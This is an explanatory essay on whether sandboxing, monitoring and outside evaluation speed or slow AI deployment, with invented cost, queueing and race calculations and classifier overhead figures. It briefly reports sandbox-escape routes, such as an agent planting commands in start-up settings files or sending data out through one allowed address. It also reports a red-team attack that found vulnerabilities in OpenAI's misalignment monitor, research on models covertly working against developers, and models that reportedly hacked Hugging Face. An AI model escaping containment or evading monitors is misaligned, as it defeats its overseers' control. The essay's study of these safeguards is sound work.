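# Whether Sandboxing, Monitoring and Third-Party Evaluation Speed or Slow the Deployment of Advanced AI

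## What the three measures are and how to tell faster from slower deployment

Sandboxing, monitoring and third-party evaluation are three ways to control an advanced AI system while people use it. Some argue that these measures speed deployment because companies and customers give more work to a system that they can contain and watch and that outsiders have tested. Others argue that they slow it because every boundary, alarm and outside test takes money and time. AI companies have lately taken a middle position, pitching outside evaluators in October 2026 as a guardrail that keeps development safe without slowing it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

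Most of the dispute concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and agents (AI systems that use tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web). Deployment means putting such a system to use, whether inside the company that developed it, with a few chosen customers or with the public.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and programs an AI system can reach. It reduces the maximum damage one failure could do, called the blast radius, but does not make the system behave better.

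Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run in most of the common kinds of sandbox. The simplest limits apply to files. In Anthropic's guide to isolating the agent, the user names the folders it may write to, normally the project folder and a few that the program needs. This choice matters because an agent that can write to the settings files the program loads at start-up can leave commands there, which will run outside the sandbox the next time someone opens the program. For network access, the sandbox blocks all addresses except those on an approved list, but an agent that can reach even one outside address can still send out any data it can read.

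A container runs the whole agent in a closed-off environment, with access to only the project folder from outside. Anthropic publishes an example container whose firewall blocks every connection not on an approved list. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel (the core of an operating system), and it gives the strongest separation. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, each session gets a virtual machine. The user's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, stays outside that machine with a separate program that issues narrower credentials. Claude Code also has a lighter built-in sandbox that covers only the shell commands the agent runs.

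A regulatory sandbox, unlike a technical one, is a legal scheme in which firms try a product under a regulator's supervision. The European Union's AI Act provides for such schemes. A firm in a regulatory sandbox may have no technical boundary around its model, so findings about these schemes do not carry over to containers and firewalls.

### Monitoring

Monitoring means checking what an AI system does or produces while it is in use. In the simplest form, a person approves each action. The agent stops, shows its next command, and waits for approval. This slows every step, and people who get too many prompts stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

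In automated screening, software does the reviewing instead of a person. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier (a model trained to sort things into categories) reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Misuse classifiers similarly screen requests and outputs on public products and block those that look dangerous, such as help with a weapon.

After the agent has acted, people or programs review the logs of what it did for signs of trouble. This doesn't slow the agent down, but it can only find harm that has already happened.

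OpenAI uses large-scale automated monitoring to check its internal agents for misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published the results of an attempt to beat this system. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks on the attempt and found several new vulnerabilities. The existence of a monitor is therefore rather weak evidence that it catches much, and a study that only counts companies "with monitoring" will group good systems with poor ones.

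Monitoring and sandboxing act at different points. An approval prompt or a classifier determines whether an action runs, while a sandbox limits what the action can touch once it is running. Anthropic therefore advises users who turn off all prompts to always run the whole agent inside a sandbox. For users of auto mode, the sandbox is an extra layer of protection.

### Third-party evaluation

Third-party evaluation is the testing of a model or its safeguards by an organization other than the developer. These evaluations vary widely in length, depth and cost.

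The most familiar kind of third-party evaluation is a time-limited test around a model's release. METR (2026) ran one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version and a "railfree" one, let it read the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering), provided a set-up guide, and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR then began running its own set of software tasks. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the work.

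OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two forms of outside check besides independent evaluations of this kind. One is a review of method. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, outsiders spent several weeks examining how the company had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with it, and OpenAI changed its procedure as a result. Asking them to repeat the experiments would have made little sense, because the work needed more computing and expertise than most outsiders have. The other form is probing by specialists, such as biologists who try out their own scenarios on a model and score how much it would help a novice.

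How long a third-party evaluation takes depends on its form, so no single figure applies to all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that fully replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing. More commonly, assessors repeat only the results that look surprising, matter for safety or fall close to a danger threshold.

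An audit examines the whole company, not only a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper includes the whole company because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. The developer may be using riskier, untested versions internally. It may also change a filter or add a tool soon after the test, so that the system in use is no longer the one tested.

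The closest thing to an audit so far is perhaps METR's (2026) review of the section on AI systems that automate research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR later updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and has since reviewed two sections of the August report. These reviews go beyond scoring a model by examining the company's reasoning, but they cover much less than an audit of the whole company would.

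Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far an audit goes. They call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with and without its filters; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable now |
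| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Parts of the system's internals; safety documents and decision records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The internals of all models; training data; any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

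The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare its written policy with what staff do in practice, so they can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 should expose even deliberate deception by a well-resourced company, and Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1, the only level feasible when they wrote, as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They argue that audits enable wider adoption but accept that the higher levels take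 more time and money, so both sides of the dispute can cite the paper.

The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with access like an employee's. The case for it is largely about timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model come too late for some of the worst dangers, because a misaligned model could do damage while its developer is using it internally, long before release. Apollo is an AI safety organisation that is paid to do this kind of work, and OpenAI has since taken it on as an assessor. It is therefore not neutral, but its argument about timing doesn't depend on its neutrality.

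Anthropic went first, and Reuters reported that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Of the four levels, this looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-3, which would require access to the internals of every model and the authority to examine any area of concern.

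OpenAI followed in November 2026 by signing a safety agreement with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Among them, Apollo examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, while Goodfire analyses models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen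 the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), welcomes the scheme and the choice of partners but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

The dispute over evaluators' access matters for speed as well as safety. An evaluator with a narrow task takes little of the developer's time and probably delays nothing, but may also find nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly acknowledges that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A developer's truthful report that embedded evaluation caused no delay could therefore mean only that the evaluation was superficial.

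### Four things that "faster" can mean

People who disagree about whether safeguards slow deployment are often talking about different outcomes. There are four worth keeping apart.

The release date is the day the first intended users get the system. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide whether to release. This cycle delays the release only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the release date. If engineers need another month to prepare the product anyway, a three-week test that runs alongside their work does not delay the release.

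Breadth of access covers who may use the system and which of its functions they can use. Developers can release a model on schedule but have it refuse certain hacking or biology tasks for the general public. A security researcher who needs those functions would still lack them after the release date. Developers can also release the model to a few users first and add more later.

Freedom is how much the system may do without asking. One can measure it by the share of actions that need approval, by the hours an agent runs unattended, or by the accounts and files it can reach. Adoption is the uptake of a released system by the people and organisations that could use it. It can stay low for years after a general release if buyers do not trust the product or have no use for it.

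A single measure can speed up one of these outcomes and slow down another. Suppose two software teams receive the same coding agent on the same day. One team installs it on its laptops and starts that afternoon, with a person approving each command. The other first spends two weeks building a container, listing the permitted network addresses and checking which passwords the agent could reach from inside. The second team starts two weeks later, but its agent can then work through the night without prompts, while the first team's agent stops whenever nobody is there to approve a command. In this example, sandboxing slows deployment as measured by days until first use and speeds it up as measured by hours of unattended work a month later.

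### Why the question is hard to settle

Finding out whether METR's test changed the release date of GPT-5.6 Sol would require knowing when OpenAI would have released the same model without the test. Nobody knows that date, and the same problem applies to every model, because we can observe only what happened.

The obvious way round this is to compare developers that use a measure with developers that do not. Write D₁ for the number of days a firm takes from finished model to release with the measure, D₀ for the number it would take without, and E for an average. The comparison then splits into two parts:

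E[D₁ | users] − E[D₀ | non-users] = E[D₁ − D₀ | users] + (E[D₀ | users] − E[D₀ | non-users])

The first term on the right is the true effect of the measure on the firms that use it. The bracket is the difference between the two groups that would exist without the measure. This difference can badly distort the comparison, as an invented example shows. A cautious firm would take 60 days to deploy without an outside test and takes 70 with one. A hastier firm skips the test and takes 40. The gap between them is 30 days, of which the test caused 10 and the difference in caution caused 20.

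The opposite error is also possible. If the richest developers commission the most outside tests and also have the most staff working on releases, tested models may come out sooner than untested ones, and the tests will appear to save time. Firms differ in caution, money, model capability and type of customer at the same time, and there are too few frontier developers to separate these effects statistically.

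News coverage also distorts the picture. People notice when a developer postpones a release over safety. But when a sandbox holds, or a tester finds a flaw early enough to fix in an afternoon, the developer doesn't withdraw or pause anything, so there is little to report. A count of public announcements will therefore include plenty of delays and almost none of the delays that safeguards prevented. It will also miss some delays, since companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a slipped date. Evaluators, for their part, have reasons to play up the value of evaluation.

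Confidentiality further limits the public record. OpenAI's published sample contract terms require evaluators to submit their publications for written approval and treat the terms of the agreement as confidential. The public will often learn how long a tester had, and what the developer did with the findings, only if the developer agrees to disclose it.

The evidence is therefore indirect, and different kinds suit different outcomes. Theory can explain how a safeguard might speed up or slow down deployment, but not how large each effect is. Controlled tests come closest to supplying the missing comparison, because an experimenter can run the same model with a safeguard on and then off, or show buyers the same product with and without a certificate. They are better for measuring cost, freedom and adoption than release dates, because each frontier model is launched only once. Usage data from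 coding agents cover real work and record how much freedom people give the agents, but the people who switch on a sandbox are the ones who wanted it. Surveys can reach thousands of organisations but collect stated reasons, which may not be the real ones. Clauses in purchase contracts and insurance policies are firmer evidence, because someone has to meet them.

The main source for release dates is the public record of releases. It can show how long an evaluation lasted, which limits how much delay the evaluation could have caused, so a three-week test cannot by itself have held a model back by much more than three weeks, plus the time for any repairs it prompted. Incident reports partly make up for the cases that cannot be observed, because the pause after a failure roughly indicates how much time a working safeguard might have saved. However, they cover only failures. When a government requires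 every developer to undergo a review, it matters less that cautious firms are more likely to choose safeguards, and researchers can compare releases before and after the rule. Other industries, from cars to medicines, have had decades of such rule changes. The comparison is imperfect because a medicine stays the same after approval, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

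## The arguments from theory for and against a speed-up

Whether a safeguard speeds deployment depends on how much a failure would cost, whether buyers can tell good products from bad ones, how long a halt would last, how much a week of delay costs, how busy the testers are, and how rivals and users respond. Each argument below comes with a small calculation. The figures are invented unless a source is named, and serve only to show when an argument holds and when it fails.

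### Capping the loss

A company that is thinking of giving work to an AI agent can compare the benefit with the expected cost of failure. Let B be the benefit, p the probability of a serious failure and L the loss if one happens. The company should deploy the agent if

B > p × L

Suppose an agent would save a company $200,000 a year by managing its customer records, but has a 2% chance each year of a failure that costs $50 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so the company should refuse to deploy it. Now suppose the company puts the agent in a sandbox from which it can reach only a small part of the records, so that no failure can cost more than $2 million. The expected loss falls to $40,000. The sandbox also cuts the benefit by a quarter, to $150,000, but this still exceeds the expected loss by $110,000, so the company should now deploy the agent.

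Monitoring mostly reduces the probability of failure, p, rather than the possible loss, L. If L stayed at $50 million, even free monitoring would have to bring p below 0.4% to justify the same deployment. That is harder to demonstrate in advance than a limit on the loss. A company can list the records an agent can reach, but it needs long experience or very good tests to know that a failure will happen less than once in 250 years of use.

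The calculation assumes that the sandbox works. If the agent sometimes escapes and causes the full $50 million loss, deployment stops being worthwhile once the sandbox fails in more than about 11% of incidents. An unreliable sandbox would still speed up deployment if everyone believed it worked, because they would underestimate the risk.

A deeper problem is that the company may not bear the loss. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in favour of licensing frontier AI, points out that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds normally fill the gap, but these all depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Suppose the company in the example has only $4 million to lose. Its expected loss without a sandbox is then $80,000, so it gains $120,000 by deploying the agent at once but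 only $110,000 by building the sandbox first. It will skip the sandbox, and other people will bear the remaining $46 million of any loss.

David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued in a September 2026 post that leading AI developers face massive product liability if their models enable a truly damaging cyberattack (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He added that customers already punish unpredictable models, so giving up some raw power for reliability makes commercial sense. On this view, companies will adopt useful safeguards without any approval process. However, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that markets and liability law often deal badly with unlikely but catastrophic risks.

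Both arguments could be right about different failures. A software company that might lose its own database has a strong reason to contain a coding agent, and the sandbox will probably lead it to use the agent more. A developer has a weaker reason to contain a model that could do more damage than the whole company is worth.

### Quality that buyers cannot check

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons". Buyers who can't spot a lemon will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. This lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, so buyers offer even less.

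The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose half of the agents on sale are safe and half are not. A safe one is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs its vendor $70,000 to supply, while an unsafe one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average value of $60,000. Vendors of safe agents would lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers work out that only unsafe agents remain and offer $20,000. Many buyers who would have paid for a safe agent now go without one.

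Buyers can escape this trap by checking for themselves, but this is expensive when each has to do it separately. Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared independent audit lowers the cost for everyone, especially organisations with little AI safety expertise. If, for example, checking costs each buyer $15,000 and a shared audit costs $450,000, the audit is cheaper once more than 30 buyers rely on it. With 50 buyers, it costs $9,000 per sale, which vendors of safe agents can cover while still making a profit. Frontier developers have far more than 50 customers. The saving is smaller than it looks, however, because an audit of a model does not cover whether a hospital, for instance, has connected it safely to its own systems.

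Brundage and colleagues give two more reasons why audits could increase adoption. Careful developers currently pay for safety work, while careless ones can spend less and make the same claims. Audits would let buyers identify the careful developers and reward them. Audits would also help with legal uncertainty, because courts have not settled what reasonable care means for a company that deploys frontier AI. A buyer that relied on a recognised audit would have evidence of its care if something went wrong.

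All of this depends on unsafe products failing the audit. Suppose the auditor in the example passes every safe agent but also some unsafe ones. Once it passes more than about 36% of the unsafe agents, buyers will pay less for a certified agent than the $79,000 it costs to supply and audit a safe one, so the safe vendors leave again. If it passes every agent, buyers learn nothing from the audits the vendors paid for.

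Audits can be weak because auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine have an incentive to please them. Brundage and colleagues warn of the "rubber stamping" that occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers or regulators could pay the auditors instead, but evidence on whether this works is limited. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight, particularly if the companies under review help design the process. Sacks alleges that METR is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff, and buyers who believe him will give METR's findings less weight even if he is wrong.

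The lemons model also overstates buyers' reluctance if we apply it to the whole market. People are buying unaudited AI on a huge scale. Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Reputation, free trials and the buyers' own experience seem to be enough for most purposes. The argument is stronger for uses where the failures that matter are rare and severe, because a trial is unlikely to reveal them.

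### Halts avoided

A safeguard that delays a release can still save time overall if it prevents a longer stop afterwards. Suppose testing adds t weeks before release, and a developer that discovers a serious flaw after release must withdraw the model for H weeks. If testing lowers the chance of such a halt by Δp, it saves time on average when

t < Δp × H

If testing takes three weeks and a halt lasts 12, testing speeds up deployment on average only if it lowers the chance of a halt by more than 25 percentage points (3/12). If that chance was only 10% to begin with, even a perfect test would prevent an average of 1.2 weeks of delay while adding three.

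Testing looks better if it runs alongside other work. If only one of the three weeks delays the release, the required fall drops from 25 percentage points to about 8. A week of halt may also do more harm than a week of delay, because by then customers have built the model into their work. If it does twice as much harm, the required fall is 12.5 points even when all three weeks delay the release.

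Repair time weakens the case for a speed-up, because a flaw takes time to fix whether a tester or a customer finds it. If the repair takes two weeks, finding the flaw early saves only 10 of the 12 weeks, and testing must lower the chance of a halt by more than 30 percentage points to speed up deployment. False alarms raise that threshold further.

Short halts are even more of a problem for the argument. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that US government restrictions on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 ended within weeks. A test that adds three weeks cannot save time by preventing a two-week halt, even if it is certain to prevent it. The test may still be worth doing for safety, which is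 a separate argument from speed.

The calculation is more favourable for an industry than for a single company. Brundage and colleagues warn that one prominent failure can set back everyone, including the safer firms, and cite the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Suppose one developer's failure would halt four developers for 12 weeks each. Preventing it would save 48 weeks of deployment, so three weeks of testing would save time overall if it lowered the chance of failure by just over 6 percentage points. But the developer that does the testing saves only 12 of those weeks itself. It will therefore tend to test too little even if the only goal is the industry's speed, and its competitors have a selfish reason to want it to test more.

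Δp is the weak point in all of these calculations. Nobody can observe it for a single model, and anyone who favours testing can justify it by assuming a high enough value.

### What a week of delay costs

Delay before release may be especially expensive for frontier models. Ball argued in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that developers recoup a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its broad release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay cuts into the short period when the model earns most. Ball had just announced that he was joining OpenAI (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). He wrote that nothing in the post was OpenAI's view, but the company stands to gain from shorter delays.

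How much a delay costs depends on how quickly the profits decline. Suppose a rival will release an equally good model in 26 weeks, after which the first model earns nothing extra. If the extra earnings are the same every week until then, a three-week delay costs the developer 12% of the total. If they instead start high and fall steadily to zero, the delay costs 22%, because the developer loses the most profitable weeks.

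The calculation assumes that the rival's date doesn't move. If both companies must undergo the same three-week test, the rival also arrives three weeks late and the first developer keeps its full 26-week lead. A delay therefore hurts a company much less when its rivals face it too. This gives developers a reason to prefer common rules to voluntary restraint, and to worry about foreign or open-weight competitors that the rules don't cover.

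Even a shared delay costs money, because companies must keep paying for the computing they have committed to buy. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part comes to roughly $800 million a week. The company could still use the computers during a delay to serve its older models or train new ones, but commitments on this scale make any pause harder to accept.

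In June, Ball criticized the way the US government had restricted new models, and much of his argument concerns uncertainty rather than the length of tests. He wrote that nobody knew what a developer had to do to win approval, so the answer would remain no until a standard existed. A developer can plan around a three-week test but not around an approval with no date or criteria. A published standard could therefore speed up release even if it added new tests.

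He also argued that safeguards improve through use. Anthropic released its model Fable with very tight restrictions, and Ball thought the company would probably have learned from large-scale public use how to loosen them without losing safety. If so, holding a model back also delays learning how to release it more freely. A staged release can teach the developer some of this at lower risk, though a few chosen customers won't try everything that millions of people would. The developer can learn from use only if it monitors that use, so this argument against long tests before release is also an argument for monitoring afterwards.

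In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball rejects a licensing system modelled on the one for medicines, because he thinks the risks of AI are too varied for a single body and such a body would concentrate too much power. But he doesn't oppose outside checks in general, and he thinks private organisations can do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

Delays to release can also widen the gap between what developers have and what the public can use. Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, quotes a prediction by Andrew Curran that this gap will grow steadily, because government review slows the release of models but not their training. But if every model came out three weeks late, the public would stay just three weeks further behind, although three weeks would mean a bigger difference in ability if progress sped up. The gap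 in time would keep growing only if each delay were longer than the last, which can happen when models have to queue for review.

### Queues for testing

In August 2026, Sacks dismissed the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans get their driving licences. His main objection was that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval while China moved ahead without the same constraints.

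Queueing theory shows why a system can work well for a while and then suddenly slow down. In the simplest model, new AI models arrive at random at an average rate of λ a month and a single tester takes them in order. The time each test needs also varies at random, and the tester can complete an average of μ a month. The mean time from arrival to the end of the test is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

If the tester can handle two models a month, the results are as follows.

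| Models arriving per month | Share of time the tester is busy | Mean time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 month |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 months |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 months |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 months |

In every row, the test takes an average of half a month, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. At 1.8 arrivals a month, the tester has enough capacity to test every model, but each model takes an average of five months to get through because a tester this busy has little spare time to catch up after several arrive together.

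The same formula shows that modest changes can greatly shorten the wait. If the tester could handle three models a month instead of two, the average wait would fall from five months to about 25 days. Exempting half of the models would have almost the same effect. Even without extra capacity or exemptions, making every test take exactly half a month would reduce the average to 2.75 months. Sacks's objection is therefore serious if the tester is nearly always busy, but it weakens as the tester gains spare time.

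Spare capacity may be hard to create. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff for frontier AI safety evaluation at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. These organisations could not have met demand if every frontier developer had asked for audits at the highest assurance level, though they could probably have expanded enough to provide broad coverage at the lower levels. In some cases even a small levy on the industry could pay for a large expansion, but skilled people are scarce. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

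A shortage of testers delays releases only if developers have to wait for the test. Under a voluntary system, busy evaluators choose the models that seem riskiest or most informative, and other developers can release theirs untested, so the shortage leads to fewer tests rather than later releases. If the law required testing before release, the same shortage would delay releases.

Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, replied to Sacks that regulated industries can thrive. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, and that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are stricter than America's. These are reasonable arguments about competition and public benefit, but they don't address the queue, because a city can have thousands of restaurants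 that all waited months for a permit. Kahn gives a better answer when he reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, many of the regulations the company has favoured exempt smaller companies or less capable models. Such exemptions would limit how many models join the queue.

The two camps are also closer than the phrase "DMV for AI" suggests. According to Ball, Sacks said in an interview that developers could not release models with new and potentially dangerous abilities to the public as soon as they were ready. Sacks was talking about models like Anthropic's Mythos, which is extraordinarily good at hacking, and seemed to favour staggering their release.

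### Racing, and heavier use of safer systems

In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks also put the United States' lead over China at only six to nine months and said that "every month counts". If developers kept training at the same speed, a fixed three-week delay to all American models would reduce that lead by about a tenth, and only once. A five-month queue would use up most of it.

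Companies race one another as well. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system, and each chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so every team has a reason to cut corners, but the winner's precautions determine the risk of disaster. More teams or greater hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. The danger also rises when the teams know more about each other's capabilities. Third-party evaluation could therefore add to the danger, since companies can learn from published test results how far behind they are. Evidence about rivals' safeguards could have the opposite effect by reassuring a careful company that others are careful too.

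A smaller example shows how competition can lead developers to skip a safeguard they would all like to use. Two developers compete for a market worth $100 million. If both test their models or both skip testing, each has an equal chance of winning. If only one skips, its head start gives it an 80% chance. Accidents cost each developer an average of $5 million with testing and $20 million without. The table shows what the first developer can expect to earn.

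| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| First developer tests | $45 million | $15 million |
| First developer skips testing | $60 million | $30 million |

The first developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip them and earn $30 million each, although each would earn $45 million if both tested. Both save the same time, so neither gains a lead. A rule requiring both to test would delay their releases but leave both better off. Brundage and colleagues likewise worry that if only some companies undergo audits, the responsible ones will be at a disadvantage.

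The result changes if the test is quick. Suppose skipping it gives a developer a 60% chance of winning instead of 80%. Each developer then earns more by testing, whatever its rival does, so no rule is necessary. In this example, testing becomes the better choice when that chance falls below 65%. The time a safeguard takes therefore affects the release date and can also determine whether competing companies use the safeguard at all.

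When a safeguard makes each use of a system less risky, people also tend to use the system more or give it more dangerous work, which economists call risk compensation. If the risk per use falls by half and use triples, expected harm is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was before. With risk halved, expected harm falls only if use less than doubles. A safeguard that works as intended can therefore speed up deployment and still increase total harm. The company with the customer records is an extreme case. Before it had a sandbox, it did not use the agent, so the expected harm was zero. With the sandbox, it uses the agent and expects to lose $40,000 a year.

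That company has still made a good decision, because it gains $150,000 in return. Likewise, if use triples and each use is as valuable as before, the benefits triple while the harm rises by only half. Most people accept this kind of trade with cars and electricity. It is harder to accept if the people harmed are not the ones who benefit, or if the harm is too large to repair.

Widespread use of the same sandbox software can also lead to large total losses, even if the software caps each company's loss. Suppose 1,000 companies rely on it, each confident that it can lose no more than $2 million. If their accidents happen independently, about 20 of them will have one in a typical year, at a total cost of up to $40 million. But if one attacker triggers the same failure in every company at once, the total could reach $2 billion.

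## Controlled tests of what safeguards cost and whether certification wins users

Controlled tests give fairly detailed figures for how much computing and delay safeguards add and how many requests they wrongly refuse. There is much less evidence on whether a certificate makes people more willing to use an AI system.

### Screening for misuse

Anthropic has published figures on the drawbacks of two generations of its misuse classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first. The company wrote a "constitution" listing allowed and forbidden content, generated training examples from it, and trained one classifier to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers. An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, because the researchers had prioritized resistance to attack over everything else.

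That version could not be sold as a product. For the next one, the researchers built the classifiers from a smaller model, lengthened the list of harmless content and reset the thresholds. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to estimate the rate precisely.

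That version screened only for chemical weapons. When Anthropic used the improved method to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, wrong refusals came to about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The rate of wrong refusals therefore depends heavily on how many kinds of weapons a classifier has to screen for.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which checks every exchange with a probe, a simple formula that works on numbers the model already computes while it writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens rarely, a larger classifier examines the request and the answer together. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

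The researchers tried this system on a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The table compares it with three earlier designs.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
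| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline claim of a 40-fold cut in computing is slightly flattering, because it compares the final system with the design that used the most computing, the one at 150 in the table. Compared with the first generation, the cut was about 29-fold. That is still very large, and it fits the figure in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The final system also resisted attacks better in Anthropic's tests, so the saving did not come from weaker protection.

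The improvement in refusals is much smaller. Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop compares the new 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The table gives production figures for both systems and shows a fall from 0.073% to 0.050%, about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Some of these refusals were presumably justified, so the rate of wrong refusals is even lower.

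Others besides Anthropic have used the two-stage idea. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, traces it to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little compute rejected most of the negatives.

### When the model becomes more capable

Safeguards were more burdensome on Anthropic's next, more dangerous models. The company launched Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocked requests went to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's statement that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above.

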